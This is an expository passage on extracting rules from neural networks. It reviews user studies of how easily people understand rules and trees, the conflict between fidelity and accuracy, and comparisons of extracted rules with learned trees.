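Experiments are needed to test whether a count reflects how well people understand a model. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, had business students use models in these formats to classify a case, check whether a statement was consistent with a model, and judge whether two models were equivalent. The researchers recorded how often the students were right, how long they took and how confident they felt.

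The students did best with tables in which every case matches exactly one entry. The eight-row loan table in the first section is one such table. If we read each row as a rule, it has eight rules and 24 antecedents, by far the worst count of any version. Larger models still led to more mistakes, slower answers and lower confidence, though the link was weaker in parts of the study.

The advantage of tables may not hold for other readers. *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) points out that none of the students had used any of the formats before. *RuleMatrix* (2018), which presents a way of drawing rules as a matrix, notes that other studies disagree about tables and that all the earlier studies showed rules as plain text.

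Piltaver and colleagues studied only trees and varied their shape. Each of the 69 respondents answered 98 questions about trees with 3 to 11 leaves. They had to classify a case, explain a classification, judge whether a tree agreed with a known rule about the subject, or identify what it showed about unusual cases. They also rated how hard eleven trees were to comprehend.

These ratings support counting rules. Each leaf of a tree corresponds to one rule, and the number of leaves had a correlation of 0.97 with the average rating of difficulty, where 1 would be a perfect match. Piltaver and colleagues also tried a measure based on the depth of the leaves:

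$$c_1 = \sum_{l} w_l\, d_l$$

Here $d_l$ is the number of tests on the path to leaf $l$, and $w_l$ is a weight that the user can choose. With every weight set to 1, this counts antecedents, because each test on the path is one antecedent of the rule. For the loan tree, the count is 1 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 9. Its correlation with people's ratings was only 0.74, so the number of rules predicted the ratings better than the number of antecedents did, although eleven trees are a small sample.

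Unlike the ratings, response times depended most on the depth of the leaf that respondents needed to reach. When they classified a case, a deeper leaf significantly lengthened the answer time in 13 of 18 comparisons and made the question seem harder in 16. The total number of leaves mattered little if the answer was near the top. A clerk using the loan tree needs only one test for an applicant with a past default, and would still need only one if the rest of the tree had fifty leaves.

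The weights in the formula can account for this. If each weight is the share of applicants who end at that leaf, $c_1$ is the average number of tests per applicant. If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the average for the loan tree is 1.75. If only one applicant in ten has a past default, and jobs and homes remain equally common, the clerk must apply an average of 2.35 tests with the same tree.

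Someone looking for new knowledge has to read much more of the tree, and the total number of leaves mattered more for this task. It was also the hardest. Students answered 64 per cent of these questions correctly, compared with 89 per cent for the most accurate group, and experts in data analysis had a larger advantage than on the other tasks.

Presentation mattered as much as size. Respondents compared pairs of trees on a scale from −3 to 3, where 3 meant one was much more comprehensible than the other. On average, they preferred a tree with 4 leaves to one with 10 by 1.92, a coloured diagram to a plain-text version of the same tree by 2.31, and meaningful names to random ones by 1.54. In each of the last two pairs, both trees have the same number of rules and antecedents.

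### The cost of a new concept

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) wanted to measure the effect of a rule set's form without interference from what people already knew. They wrote rules by hand about which foods or medicines suited various aliens, and made them resemble the rules a learning program produces. Of the 900 people they recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, only 367 passed the practice questions and stayed in the analysis, so the results describe people who could already follow such rules.

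In each task, participants used the rules to predict the system's recommendation, check a given recommendation, or decide whether changing one fact about the alien would change the outcome. The table shows how many seconds, on average, each change to the rules added to the time participants took to answer correctly.

| Change to the rule set | Medicines | Foods |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
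| One more term in each conclusion | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more new concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| One more appearance of each input condition | 1.9 | 0.9 |

A new concept here is a combination of conditions that several rules use. In the loan example, "financially secure" might mean having a steady job or owning a home. Each new concept added about as much time as five or six extra lines. This effect was significant for both subjects. The effects of length were significant for only one, and repeating conditions had no significant effect for either.

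Lage and colleagues found that participants answered 13 seconds faster for medicines and 8 seconds faster for foods when the rules spelled out the conditions in full each time than when each concept was named and defined on its own line. They had expected the named concepts to help. This result is a problem for decompositional methods, which often produce one intermediate concept for each hidden unit. A rule set that defines "hidden unit 7" once and then refers to it may be shorter but take longer to use. Lage and colleagues leave open whether familiar concepts would be easier, and they cite an experiment by Schmid and colleagues in which recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes made people faster.

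None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, probably because the instructions put accuracy ahead of speed. The kind of question did affect accuracy. People were slowest and made the most mistakes when asked whether changing one fact would change the outcome, which is what a refused applicant is likely to ask.

The rule sets in all these experiments were small. Lage and colleagues used at most ten lines in their experiment on length, and Piltaver and colleagues warn against applying their results to much larger trees. A thousand rules are almost certainly harder to follow than ten, but these experiments do not show when a rule set becomes too long to use, or whether cutting one from a thousand rules to five hundred would help anyone.

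### Rules that experts accept

People can apply a rule correctly and still not believe it. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) give the example of a model in which the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered days, which nobody should accept even though it is easy to apply. They therefore distinguish three properties. A model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, more justifiable if it violates fewer constraints from existing knowledge, and more plausible if a user is more likely to accept it.

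The number of antecedents relates mainly to comprehensibility, but the position paper *Comprehensible Classification Models* (Freitas, 2014) argues against relying on it alone. Size ignores what the conditions mean, and some users prefer larger models. Size also describes the whole model, while a person who wants to understand one decision needs only the part that produced it. Piltaver and colleagues addressed this last point by measuring the depth of the leaf behind each answer.

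Fürnkranz and colleagues describe several cases of this last kind. Kononenko reported in 1993 that medical experts rejected rules from a decision tree because they were too short. The experts preferred a method that listed every attribute of a patient with a weight for or against the diagnosis. In a later study by Gamberger and Lavrač, medical experts found rules more plausible when they came with "supporting factors", extra attributes that the rule did not need but that differed markedly between patients with and without the condition. Experts like these might also object to the short rules in the breast-cancer rule sets that Kodavanti and colleagues evolved, which had 1.5 antecedents on average.

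Part of the explanation may be that a rule can serve either to tell classes apart or to describe them. "Has a trunk" is enough to pick out an elephant among other animals, but a description would add that elephants are large, heavy and grey, with tusks and big ears. Most learning programs look for the shortest rule that separates the classes, so they produce rules like "has a trunk". An expert who expects a description will find such a rule too sparse, even if it classifies every case correctly.

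Familiarity with the subject also seems to affect how easy a model is to understand. Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) had students compare pairs of models, some about labour agreements and some about prescribing contact lenses. Fürnkranz and colleagues report that the students found larger models easier to understand for labour agreements, which they were expected to know something about, and smaller ones easier for contact lenses. Piltaver and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that complexity makes models harder to understand, so it only weakly supports either view.

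Experts also care about the direction of a rule's conditions. A monotonicity constraint requires that a model should not penalise what experts know to be favourable. Suppose that $f(x)$ is 1 if the lender approves applicant $x$ and 0 if not, and that applicant $x'$ is the same as $x$ except for also having a steady job. The constraint is then

$$f(x') \geq f(x)$$

for every such pair. With three yes/no features, there are four pairs to check for each feature, or twelve in all. The loan rules pass all twelve checks, since a job or a home never turns an approval into a refusal, and a past default never turns a refusal into an approval.

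Pazzani, Mani and Shankle tested the effect of such constraints in *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (2001). They ran a rule-learning program with and without the constraints on two medical problems, screening for dementia and assessing the risk of intellectual disability. With the constraints, the program ignored attribute values that generally pointed to a different class from the one the rule predicted. Experts said they would, on average, be more willing to use the constrained rules in practice, and these rules were at least as accurate as the others. The result shows that two rule sets of similar accuracy can differ in how acceptable they are to experts, although stated willingness to use a rule doesn't show that experts would use it well.

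These programs learned rules directly from data, but applying the same idea to rule extraction can hide a network's faults. Suppose that a lender's network refuses some homeowners who have savings but would approve them if they had none. A faithful rule set has to include this behavior, and experts will rightly object to the rule. An extraction method with a monotonicity constraint would leave it out. The extracted rules would then look more sensible than the network is, and a reader looking for the network's faults would miss one of the worst.

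### When longer rules seem more plausible

Fürnkranz and colleagues tested whether people find shorter rules more plausible. They recruited people online, showed them pairs of learned rules and asked which rule in each pair seemed more plausible. The rules in a pair had the same conclusion and covered about the same number of cases, but one was longer. In one pair, the short rule was that a mushroom is edible if it smells of anise, and the long rule was that it is edible if it has broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, one ring and a brown spore print.

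The table shows the correlation between the difference in the rules' length and people's preferences. A positive number means people tended to prefer the longer rule, and a negative one the shorter.

| Subject | Pairs of rules | Judgments | Correlation | Correlation after testing "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents by country | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | – |
| Quality of life in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
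| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | – |
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

People significantly preferred longer rules on two of the four subjects, cities and mushrooms, and length made no clear difference on the other two.

One possible reason is that readers misunderstand "and". Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party usually invites people from both groups, not only those who are both. A reader who interprets a rule the same way will think that each added condition makes it cover more cases, when it covers fewer. To check this, Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the experiment with new participants, who first had to pass test questions in which one rule contained conditions that could not all be true. The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms (last column of the table).

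The failure rates in the entry quiz may matter more for rule extraction than the preferences do. With the new questions, they rose from 11 to 31 per cent for cities and from 13 to 44 per cent for mushrooms. Counting antecedents assumes the reader knows how they combine, and many participants apparently did not.

An experiment by Tversky and Kahneman suggests another reason. They described a woman called Linda as outspoken and concerned with social justice, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. They found that 85 per cent of participants chose the second, although adding a condition can never make something more probable. The extra detail made the second option fit Linda's description better, and people judged by that fit. An extra antecedent may make a rule more convincing in the same way.

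In a further experiment, Fürnkranz and colleagues told participants how well each film rule had performed. For example, one rule applied to 995 films and was correct for about 52 per cent of them, while another applied to 55 films and was correct for about 53 per cent. The percentage affected people's preferences (a correlation of 0.24), but the number of films did not, even though a percentage based on 55 films is much less reliable. Longer rules tend to cover fewer cases and fit them more closely, so showing readers these figures could lead them to prefer rules that fit a small sample by chance.

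These results show that a rule can seem plausible because of a misreading or a bias, so a method that made its rules as plausible as possible could end up exploiting both. The results do not show that designers should make rules longer, because the researchers did not expect participants to have expert knowledge of the subjects or require them to check whether the rules were correct.

Trust in the system as a whole raises a similar problem. Lage and colleagues cite Bussone and colleagues' study of systems that advise doctors. Very detailed explanations increased trust but also led people to rely on the system too much. Short explanations, or none at all, prevented this but lowered trust. More trust is an improvement only if it is warranted, so a trust rating by itself is not evidence that an explanation worked.

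### Michie's test

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of machine learning, proposed a more demanding test in *Machine Learning in the Next Five Years* (1988), which set out three criteria for a learning program. The weak criterion requires the program to get better at its task as it sees more data. The strong criterion also requires it to state what it has learned in explicit symbolic form. The ultra-strong criterion adds that a person who studies this statement must then perform better at the task.

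A network with a set of extracted rules could meet the strong criterion even if nobody could follow the rules. Testing the ultra-strong criterion would require two groups of people. For the loan unit, one group might study a list of past applicants and decisions, and the other the same list together with the rules. Both groups would then decide on new applicants, and the rules have helped only if the second group does better.

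Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues ran tests of this kind in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018). They used logic programs, which resemble if-then rules but can also describe relations between things, such as being someone's grandparent. In one experiment, participants could not work out a relation from examples alone but could apply it correctly after reading a definition produced by a learning program. In another, comprehension depended on the program's complexity and on whether its intermediate concepts had meaningful names. Fürnkranz and colleagues took their definition of comprehensibility, based on mistakes with new cases, from this work.

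A learned description can also make people worse at a task. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2021) compared people who learned simple two-player games on their own with people who had a machine-learned theory to help them. Some theories helped, but others left people playing significantly worse than those who had no help. According to the researchers, a theory must be simple enough for a person to learn, and applying it must take less mental effort than working out the answer in the obvious way.

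The second limit is easy to overlook when counting rules. A short rule can require a lot of calculation, as the weighted sum in the first table of this section does, and a reader may do better by ignoring the rule. A count also cannot measure harm, since at worst it suggests that a rule set is useless. However, the programs in both studies learned their descriptions directly from examples, so neither study tested rules extracted from a neural network.

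### What extraction papers have measured

The experiments above measured different things. Lage's group and Huysmans's group mainly tested whether people could use a model's rules correctly and quickly. Pazzani's group measured acceptance, Fürnkranz's group measured plausibility, and Muggleton's group tested whether reading the rules improved people's own performance.

Papers that propose extraction methods mostly report none of these. Craven counted tests and features, and Kodavanti and colleagues counted antecedents. Nguyen and colleagues used fidelity, the number of rules and constraints, and what they call transparency, meaning how easily a person can inspect the rules. *Comprehensible Credit-Scoring Knowledge Visualization Using Decision Tables and Diagrams* (Mues, Huysmans and colleagues, 2004) displays extracted credit rules in different formats and compares how compact these are.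 Its four authors later worked on the 2011 experiment with business students, one of the few cases in which extraction researchers went on to test formats on people.

The field's stated aim is more ambitious than these measurements. Craven required a comprehensible description, but *Using rule extraction to improve the comprehensibility of predictive models* calls for a "maximally comprehensible" one. Researchers usually measure fidelity directly but use size as a proxy for comprehensibility, which the user studies support only for small models of the same form.

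Even a user study can test the wrong thing if it checks only whether people apply the rules correctly. Suppose that a reader does so 95 per cent of the time, and that the rules agree with the network on 90 per cent of cases. If there are only two possible answers and the reader's mistakes are unrelated to those of the rules, the reader will predict the network's answer correctly in

$$0.95 \times 0.90 + 0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.86$$

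or 86 per cent of cases. The second term covers the cases in which the reader's mistake happens to cancel out the rules' mistake. A study that marked the reader's answers against the rules would report 95 per cent, and would overstate how well the reader understood the network.

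## Describing the network or describing the data

Most researchers have wanted extracted rules to score high on both fidelity and accuracy. Zhou argues that this is often impossible, and that people try for both only because they confuse two different goals.

### When fidelity and accuracy conflict

The argument grew out of an experiment in *Extracting Symbolic Rules from Trained Neural Network Ensembles* (Zhou, Jiang and Chen, 2003), which presented REFNE, a pedagogical method for ensembles, which are groups of networks that make predictions together. Ensembles usually predict better than a single network but are even harder to understand. REFNE generates inputs, records the ensemble's prediction for each, and derives rules from the results. With one configuration, the rules matched the ensemble closely but were only moderately accurate. With another, they matched it less well but predicted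 better than the ensemble itself. The four standard criteria did not determine which configuration a user should prefer, a question Zhou later raised.

The conflict arises wherever the network is wrong: rules that copy the error lose accuracy, and rules that correct it lose fidelity.

For problems with two possible answers, simple arithmetic shows how the measures are related. Let $p$ be the network's accuracy. Let $a$ be the share of all cases in which the rules correct an error by the network, and $b$ the share in which they spoil a right answer. The rules are then right wherever the network is right, minus $b$ and plus $a$:

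$$\text{rule accuracy} = p + a - b$$

With only two answers, exactly one side is right whenever the rules and the network disagree. Every disagreement is therefore either a correction or a spoiled answer, which gives

$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - a - b$$

Suppose a network is right on 90 of 100 cases, and a set of rules corrects six of its ten errors but gets two of its right answers wrong. The rules are right on 90 + 6 − 2 = 94 cases and agree with the network on 100 − 6 − 2 = 92. Making them agree with the network on every case (full fidelity) would undo the six corrections as well as the two mistakes, lowering their accuracy to 90 per cent. The table compares these rules with others for the same network.

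| Rule set | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy (%) | Fidelity (%) | Network errors repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the network | 0 | 0 | 90 | 100 | 10 |
| Rules in the example | 6 | 2 | 94 | 92 | 4 |
| Same rules without the spoiled answers | 6 | 0 | 96 | 94 | 4 |
| Rules that only spoil answers | 0 | 8 | 82 | 92 | 10 |
| Rules that are always right | 10 | 0 | 100 | 90 | 0 |

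Fidelity and accuracy do conflict, but only over the cases that the network gets wrong, which are ten per cent of cases here and would be one per cent for a network with 99 per cent accuracy. Correcting the rules' errors on cases that the network gets right improves both measures, as the third row shows. Each extra point of fidelity lowers accuracy by a point only when no such errors remain.

The same formulas give $a$ and $b$ from published figures. On Craven's promoter task, where the networks were 90.6 per cent accurate, Trepan's trees were 87.4 per cent accurate and had a fidelity of 89.1 per cent. The trees must therefore have corrected the networks on about 4 per cent of cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on about 7 per cent. They could have improved considerably on both measures, so the dilemma was not what limited them. The dilemma matters more when the rules predict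 better than the network, and Zhou notes that many researchers had observed such cases.

When there are three or more possible answers, the rules and the network can also give different wrong answers to the same case. This lowers fidelity but does not affect the comparison of their accuracy.

### Zhou's two goals

Zhou calls one of the goals rule extraction *using* neural networks, which means training a network in order to get a model that is both accurate and readable. Zhou considers this the main purpose of the field. The rules don't have to match the network to serve this goal, so Zhou drops fidelity and judges the rules by accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility.

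The other goal is rule extraction *for* neural networks, which means finding out how a trained network works. The rules should reproduce the network's mistakes as well as its correct outputs. Zhou drops accuracy as a criterion and keeps fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility. Zhou counts it as a disadvantage if the rules are more accurate than the network, because they then fail to show what the network does.

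Someone using REFNE should therefore choose the more accurate configuration to get a good classifier and the more faithful one to study the ensemble.

In practice, it helps to ask which model will make the decisions. In the first section's example, a bank that replaces the loan unit with the shortened, more accurate rule will make better loans. If the bank keeps the unit and gives the rule to an auditor, the auditor will wrongly believe that the bank refuses to lend to jobless homeowners.

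Zhou's list for the second goal still contains a conflict between consistency and fidelity. Suppose two training sessions produce networks that disagree on 8 per cent of new cases. Perfectly faithful rule sets will also disagree on 8 per cent, and an extraction method could make them more consistent only by making at least one less faithful. If the aim is to describe a particular network, low consistency may result from the training procedure, and the extraction method should not hide it. Zhou's argument for dropping accuracy seems to apply to consistency too.

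Researchers still mix the two goals. *CORTEX* (2025), which introduces a method for extracting rules and trees, combines correctness, fidelity, completeness and robustness to estimate how well a rule set represents the underlying model's reasoning. But a rule set that corrects one of the model's errors gains correctness and loses fidelity, because it no longer matches the model. A combined score can hide this loss because the gain offsets it.

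Inferring fidelity from accuracy is also a mistake. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) presents a method for extracting rules as a logic program, and treats the rules' high accuracy as a sign of high fidelity. In one design, the network was 95.2 per cent accurate and the rules 94 per cent. Those figures are consistent with a fidelity anywhere from 89.2 per cent, if the rules and the network made entirely different mistakes, to 98.8 per cent, if the rules repeated all of the network's mistakes.

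### Diagnosing a sick patient

The best-known defence of fidelity comes from work on extracting state machines from recurrent networks. Jacobsson (2006), in *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, compares a faulty network to a sick patient and an extraction method to a doctor's instrument. An instrument that showed how the patient would be if completely healthy would be of little use. In Jacobsson's view, methods that aim for accuracy have the same flaw, because they describe a network without its faults.

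Many earlier methods for recurrent networks aimed for accuracy, often for good reason. In grammar induction, for example, researchers train a network on strings of symbols that follow unknown rules and then try to recover those rules. Some extracted machines were equivalent to the one that generated the strings. This is an excellent result for someone who wants the grammar, but if the network wrongly accepted certain strings, the recovered grammar would not show this error.

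Jacobsson suggests using faithful machines to debug networks, because they reproduce the networks' errors. A researcher could mark the states of the extracted machine in which errors occur, then trace the errors back to the situations that lead to them. It might even be possible to adjust the network's weights only in those situations.

Fidelity also has the practical advantage that it can be measured without knowing the right answer. Jacobsson's own method, CrySSMEx, can model simulated systems other than networks, including a chaotic one. If such a system has no task to perform, accuracy is undefined, but one can still check whether the extracted machine behaves as the system does.

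The comparison with a patient also shows why a single fidelity score is not enough. In the worked example, the rules agreed with the network on 92 per cent of all cases but on only four of its ten errors, so they would be of little use for diagnosis. The rules in the fourth row of the table have the same fidelity and repeat all ten errors, although they also point to eight faults that the network does not have. The problem arose in practice with Towell and Shavlik's splice-junction rules, which agreed with the network on only 31 per cent of its errors.

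Anyone who wants to diagnose a network should therefore measure fidelity separately on the cases it gets wrong. In terms of the formulas above, this is

$$\text{fidelity on errors} = 1 - \frac{a}{1 - p}$$

or 1 − 0.06/0.10 = 40 per cent in the example. The calculation requires the correct answers, since without them nobody can tell which cases are errors. So although Zhou is right that the accuracy of the rules does not matter for this goal, the data needed to measure it still does.

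### Why not learn the rules directly?

A tree trained directly on the data cannot show how a particular network works, because it was built without the network. But for someone who only wants an accurate and readable model, training a network first is optional. Zhou accepts that people should use another technique where it predicts better than a network. Extraction also does not avoid the computational difficulty of learning rules from data. Zhou cites a result by Golea that both tasks are NP-hard in many cases, which means that no known method solves every instance quickly.

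Craven's defence of extraction depends on the concept of inductive bias. Infinitely many models can fit any fixed set of training examples, so every learning method needs a way to choose one. A method's inductive bias consists of the range of models it can represent and the order in which it prefers them, and no single bias suits every problem.

Sometimes a network is suitable because of what it can represent. Q-learning, a method of learning from rewards, needs a model that outputs continuous values and can be updated after each example. According to Craven, few if any rule learners met both requirements. The lift controller from which Craven extracted a four-test tree belongs to this area of machine learning. Recurrent networks can also carry information from one moment to the next, which most rule learners could not do.

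In other cases, a rule learner could handle the problem but the network predicts better. Here the argument needs another step, because the result is still a tree or a set of rules. If the extracted tree predicts well, a direct learner could in principle have found it, and the network's greater range cannot explain why the learner did not.

The network can provide better training data. Real labels contain noise, such as a reliable borrower who defaulted after an accident, and a tree learner may build a branch around such a case. A network that has learned the general pattern will often give the case a more typical label. It can also label new inputs, as it does for Trepan. In *NeC4.5*, Zhou and Jiang (2004) train an ensemble, replace the original labels with its answers, use it to generate extra examples, and train a decision tree on the new data. This is extraction using networks in Zhou's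 sense, since the ensemble serves only to improve the tree. But if the ensemble has learned a false pattern, the tree will learn that pattern from its labels.

### A test on 27 data sets

Craven's extracted trees mostly beat directly learned ones, but the tasks were chosen because networks did well on them. Löfström and Johansson (2005), in *Predicting the Benefit of Rule Extraction*, asked how often extraction would help on a wider range of problems. They prepared two versions of each of 27 public data sets, one with the original inputs and one with the inputs recoded as yes/no values.

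For each version they ran 50 rounds, dividing the data differently each time. In each round they trained six models: a single network, four kinds of network committee, and a decision tree. They then used CART, a standard tree-learning program, to train one tree on the original labels and another on each model's predictions. Because the same program built both trees, any difference in accuracy had to come from the labels. They called a data set suitable for extraction if the tree trained on predictions was more accurate in more than half of the comparisons.

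Most data sets were unsuitable. The counts below follow from the percentages that Löfström and Johansson report.

| Comparisons included | Suitable, original inputs | Suitable, recoded inputs |
|---|---|---|
| All six models in each round | 6 of 27 | 7 of 27 |
| Only the best model in each round | 10 of 27 | 11 of 27 |

The second row matters more in practice because nobody would deliberately extract rules from a poor model. Even so, on about three fifths of the data sets, a user who wanted a readable tree would usually have done at least as well without a network. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin goes further and recommends using interpretable models from the start for high-stakes decisions.

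The test may be somewhat unfair to extraction. CART is not a specialised extraction program, and Löfström and Johansson expect that a specialised one would win more often. Their procedure replaced labels but did not use the networks to label newly generated inputs. The figures for all six models also include trees extracted from another tree, which is not what the method is meant for.

Löfström and Johansson then tried to predict which data sets were suitable from simple characteristics such as size. Extraction was more likely to help on data sets with many examples and input features but few classes. For the recoded data with all models included, a small decision tree predicted suitability correctly for 25 of the 27 data sets, while always guessing "unsuitable" would have been right for 20. With the original inputs, the tree was right for 19 and the constant guess for 21. They used different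 settings for the tree-learning program for each of these results, so the best figure may be too optimistic. Such a prediction is a poor basis for deciding whether to train a network.

### Recent comparisons

Kodavanti and colleagues came close to isolating what a network adds by running the same evolutionary rule learner on a network's answers and on the original labels. With no pressure to keep the rules short, the learner produced long rule sets, and those extracted from the network were more accurate than those learned from the labels in seven of nine comparisons on middle cases and eight of nine on extreme cases. The average gains were 0.6 and 1.5 percentage points, respectively. Short rule sets extracted from the network had no such advantage.

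Kodavanti and colleagues think the network helps by smoothing noise in the labels. If so, it makes sense that the advantage disappeared for very short rule sets, which have little capacity to fit noise. The result is awkward for anyone who wants to use networks to get readable models, since the network helped mainly when the rules were too long to read comfortably.

*xDNN(ASP)* reports a much larger gain. In its two best designs, the extracted rules were 94 per cent accurate, against 84.4 per cent for a decision tree built with Weka, a common machine-learning toolkit. But that tree is a single baseline, and a stronger method trained directly on the data might have narrowed the gap.

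In *MotherTree*, Wang and Johansson (2026) made a broader comparison, across 64 classification tasks. They trained trees on the original labels and, in a procedure known as distillation, on labels from TabPFN. TabPFN is a network trained in advance on many artificial data tables. Given some labelled examples from a new task, it can classify further cases without retraining. Each tree could be at most five tests deep, so it had at most 31 tests, the same limit that Craven set for most of Trepan's trees.

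The next table gives AUC scores for two tree learners on tasks with at most 200 training examples. CART chooses one test at a time, while GradTree adjusts all the tests together by gradual optimisation, as is done for networks. For two classes, AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Collection and type of task | CART, direct | CART, distilled | GradTree, direct | GradTree, distilled |
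|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabArena, two classes | 0.670 | 0.659 | 0.635 | 0.655 |
| TabArena, more classes | 0.779 | 0.780 | 0.723 | 0.715 |
| OpenML, two classes | 0.759 | 0.748 | 0.725 | 0.752 |
| OpenML, more classes | 0.802 | 0.795 | 0.746 | 0.774 |

Distillation made CART slightly worse in three of the four rows and left it almost unchanged in the other. It improved GradTree in three rows, but even then GradTree did no better than CART in most of them. At this sample size, a user could gain more by choosing a better direct learner than by adding a network. But with up to 1,000 examples, CART trained on TabPFN's labels had the best average rank of all the methods. This fits Löfström and Johansson's finding that extraction does better on larger data sets, though 1,000 examples is still few for many applications.

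Wang and Johansson's results also support Craven's emphasis on bias. Their comparison includes DL85, which searches for the tree that best fits the training data instead of choosing one test at a time. On the two-class TabArena tasks, DL85 scored 0.604, well below CART's 0.670. With so few examples, the best-fitting tree is often the wrong one, so searching the same data more thoroughly does not help. A learner needs some other basis for choosing between trees, and a network could provide one.

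Distillation has clearer benefits when nobody needs to read the resulting model. *Distilling Tabular Foundation Models for Structured Health Data* (2026) used networks of the same general kind as TabPFN to train LightGBM, a program that combines many decision trees into one model. The distilled models kept 98.8 to 99.6 per cent of the networks' AUC and did better than LightGBM trained directly with its default settings. They took about 7 milliseconds to produce predictions, compared with 187 for the fastest network. Two similar programs sometimes kept more than 100 per cent of the AUC, which is possible because the figure compares overall scores, not individual answers. It therefore measures success at Zhou's first goal but is a poor measure of fidelity. Each tree consists of readable tests, but a person would have to add up the outputs of all the trees to follow a single decision.

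Wang and Johansson's new method, MotherTree, uses a network to produce a readable tree without extracting anything from a trained classifier. They train the network on artificial tasks to take a table of labelled examples as input and output a complete decision tree. On the two-class TabArena tasks with 200 examples, its trees scored 0.692, the best result of any method they tried, although on tasks with more classes they fell well behind CART. The trees reflect the network's preference for certain kinds of tree, which is what Craven wanted from networks. But the network never classifies a case itself, so the tree has no network answers to match and fidelity doesn't apply. The tree is judged by its accuracy and by whether people can read it.

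## Why faithful rule sets grow too large to read

Thrun's ten thousand rules for the robot arm covered only 84.4 per cent of its positions. A better algorithm might have covered more with fewer rules. But for some functions, no algorithm can produce a short rule set, because the form of the rules sets a minimum length.

### One function in several rule languages

Suppose that a unit has ten yes/no inputs with equal weights and outputs 1 when at least five of them are on. A single M-of-N rule describes it. Plain if-then rules need one rule for each way of choosing five inputs from ten:

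$$\binom{10}{5} = 252$$

None of these rules is redundant. Consider a case with exactly five inputs on. Any valid rule that covers it must require all five, because otherwise the rule would also cover a case with only four. Such a rule cannot cover any other case with exactly five inputs on, so the 252 such cases need 252 rules.

*Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) measures the complexity of an M-of-N rule by the length of this expansion, which is M times the number of ways to choose M conditions from N. A 5-of-10 rule fits on one line but expands to 5 × 252 = 1,260 antecedents.

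The problem is worse for parity functions, which output 1 when an odd number of their inputs are on. Changing any one input changes the answer, so a plain rule for ten-input parity must include all ten inputs and covers only one case. Half of the 1,024 cases have an odd number of inputs on, so the rule set needs 512 rules, with 5,120 antecedents in total.

A small network can compute the same function with ten hidden units. The first outputs 1 if at least one input is on, the second if at least two are on, and so on. The output unit adds the first unit's output, subtracts the second's, and keeps alternating. With seven inputs on, the total is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and with six it is 0. This network has 121 weights and biases. For twenty inputs, the same design needs 441, while the number of plain rules rises to 524,288.

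The next table gives the size of both functions in four languages. The state machine reads the ten inputs one at a time.

| Language | At least 5 of 10 | Ten-input parity |
|---|---|---|
| Plain if-then rules | 252 rules | 512 rules |
| Tree with one input per test | 462 branches | 1,024 branches |
| Rules with M-of-N conditions | 1 rule | 5 rules |
| State machine | 6 states | 2 states |

The five parity rules have the form "at least 3 AND NOT at least 4". The state machine for parity is tiny because it only tracks whether the count so far is odd or even.

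Choosing the right language can greatly shrink a rule set, but no language does this for every function. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ yes/no functions of ten yes/no inputs. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ descriptions are shorter than 1,000 bits, so in any language almost all of these functions need at least 1,000 bits. Trained networks do not compute random functions, so their rules may be shorter, but only experiments can show by how much.

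### Exact trees for small networks

Most modern networks use ReLU units (rectified linear units), which output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Once we know which hidden units are on (have positive sums), the network reduces to a weighted sum of its inputs. Nguyen and colleagues used this fact in 2020 to convert networks into exactly equivalent decision trees. Each test in the tree checks whether one hidden unit is on, starting from the first layer. A complete path gives one inequality in the inputs for each hidden unit, plus a formula for the output.

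They illustrate the method with exclusive-or, which is parity with two inputs. One network for it adds the outputs of two hidden units, ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁). The first unit is on if *x*₁ is larger, the second if *x*₂ is larger, and both are off if the inputs are equal. There are four on/off patterns, but the units cannot both be on, so the program deletes that branch and keeps the other three.

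In the experiments, the networks had two hidden layers of five units each, which allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns. The exact trees had far fewer rules, from about 10 to 282 on average depending on the task, partly because some patterns are geometrically impossible. With two inputs, each first-layer unit corresponds to a line in the plane, and five lines divide a plane into at most 16 regions, so at least half of that layer's 32 patterns cannot occur.

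Nguyen and colleagues compared the exact trees with two kinds of approximation. C5, a successor to C4.5, learned ordinary trees from the network's outputs. Extended C-Net, their second method, learned a tree from the outputs of the last hidden layer and translated the tree's tests back into inequalities in the inputs. The exact trees had 100 per cent fidelity on every task.

| Task | Exact tree, rules | Extended C-Net, rules / fidelity (%) | C5, rules / fidelity (%) |
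|---|---|---|---|
| Points inside or outside a circle | 13.4 | 11.1 / 98.6 | 38.7 / 97.5 |
| Banknotes | 45.7 | 3.9 / 99.8 | 12.1 / 98.9 |
| Satellite images | 80.9 | 38.6 / 98.9 | 70.8 / 96.8 |
| Particle collisions | 109.9 | 43.1 / 86.8 | 86.4 / 84.9 |
| Simulated sheepdog driving a flock | 282.0 | 347.0 / 98.3 | 1,098.0 / 92.7 |

The last 0.2 points of fidelity required about 42 extra rules for the banknotes, but for the sheepdog, the exact tree was the smallest of the three. C5 tests one input at a time, so it needs many small steps to approximate a slanted boundary that the exact tree can represent with one inequality.

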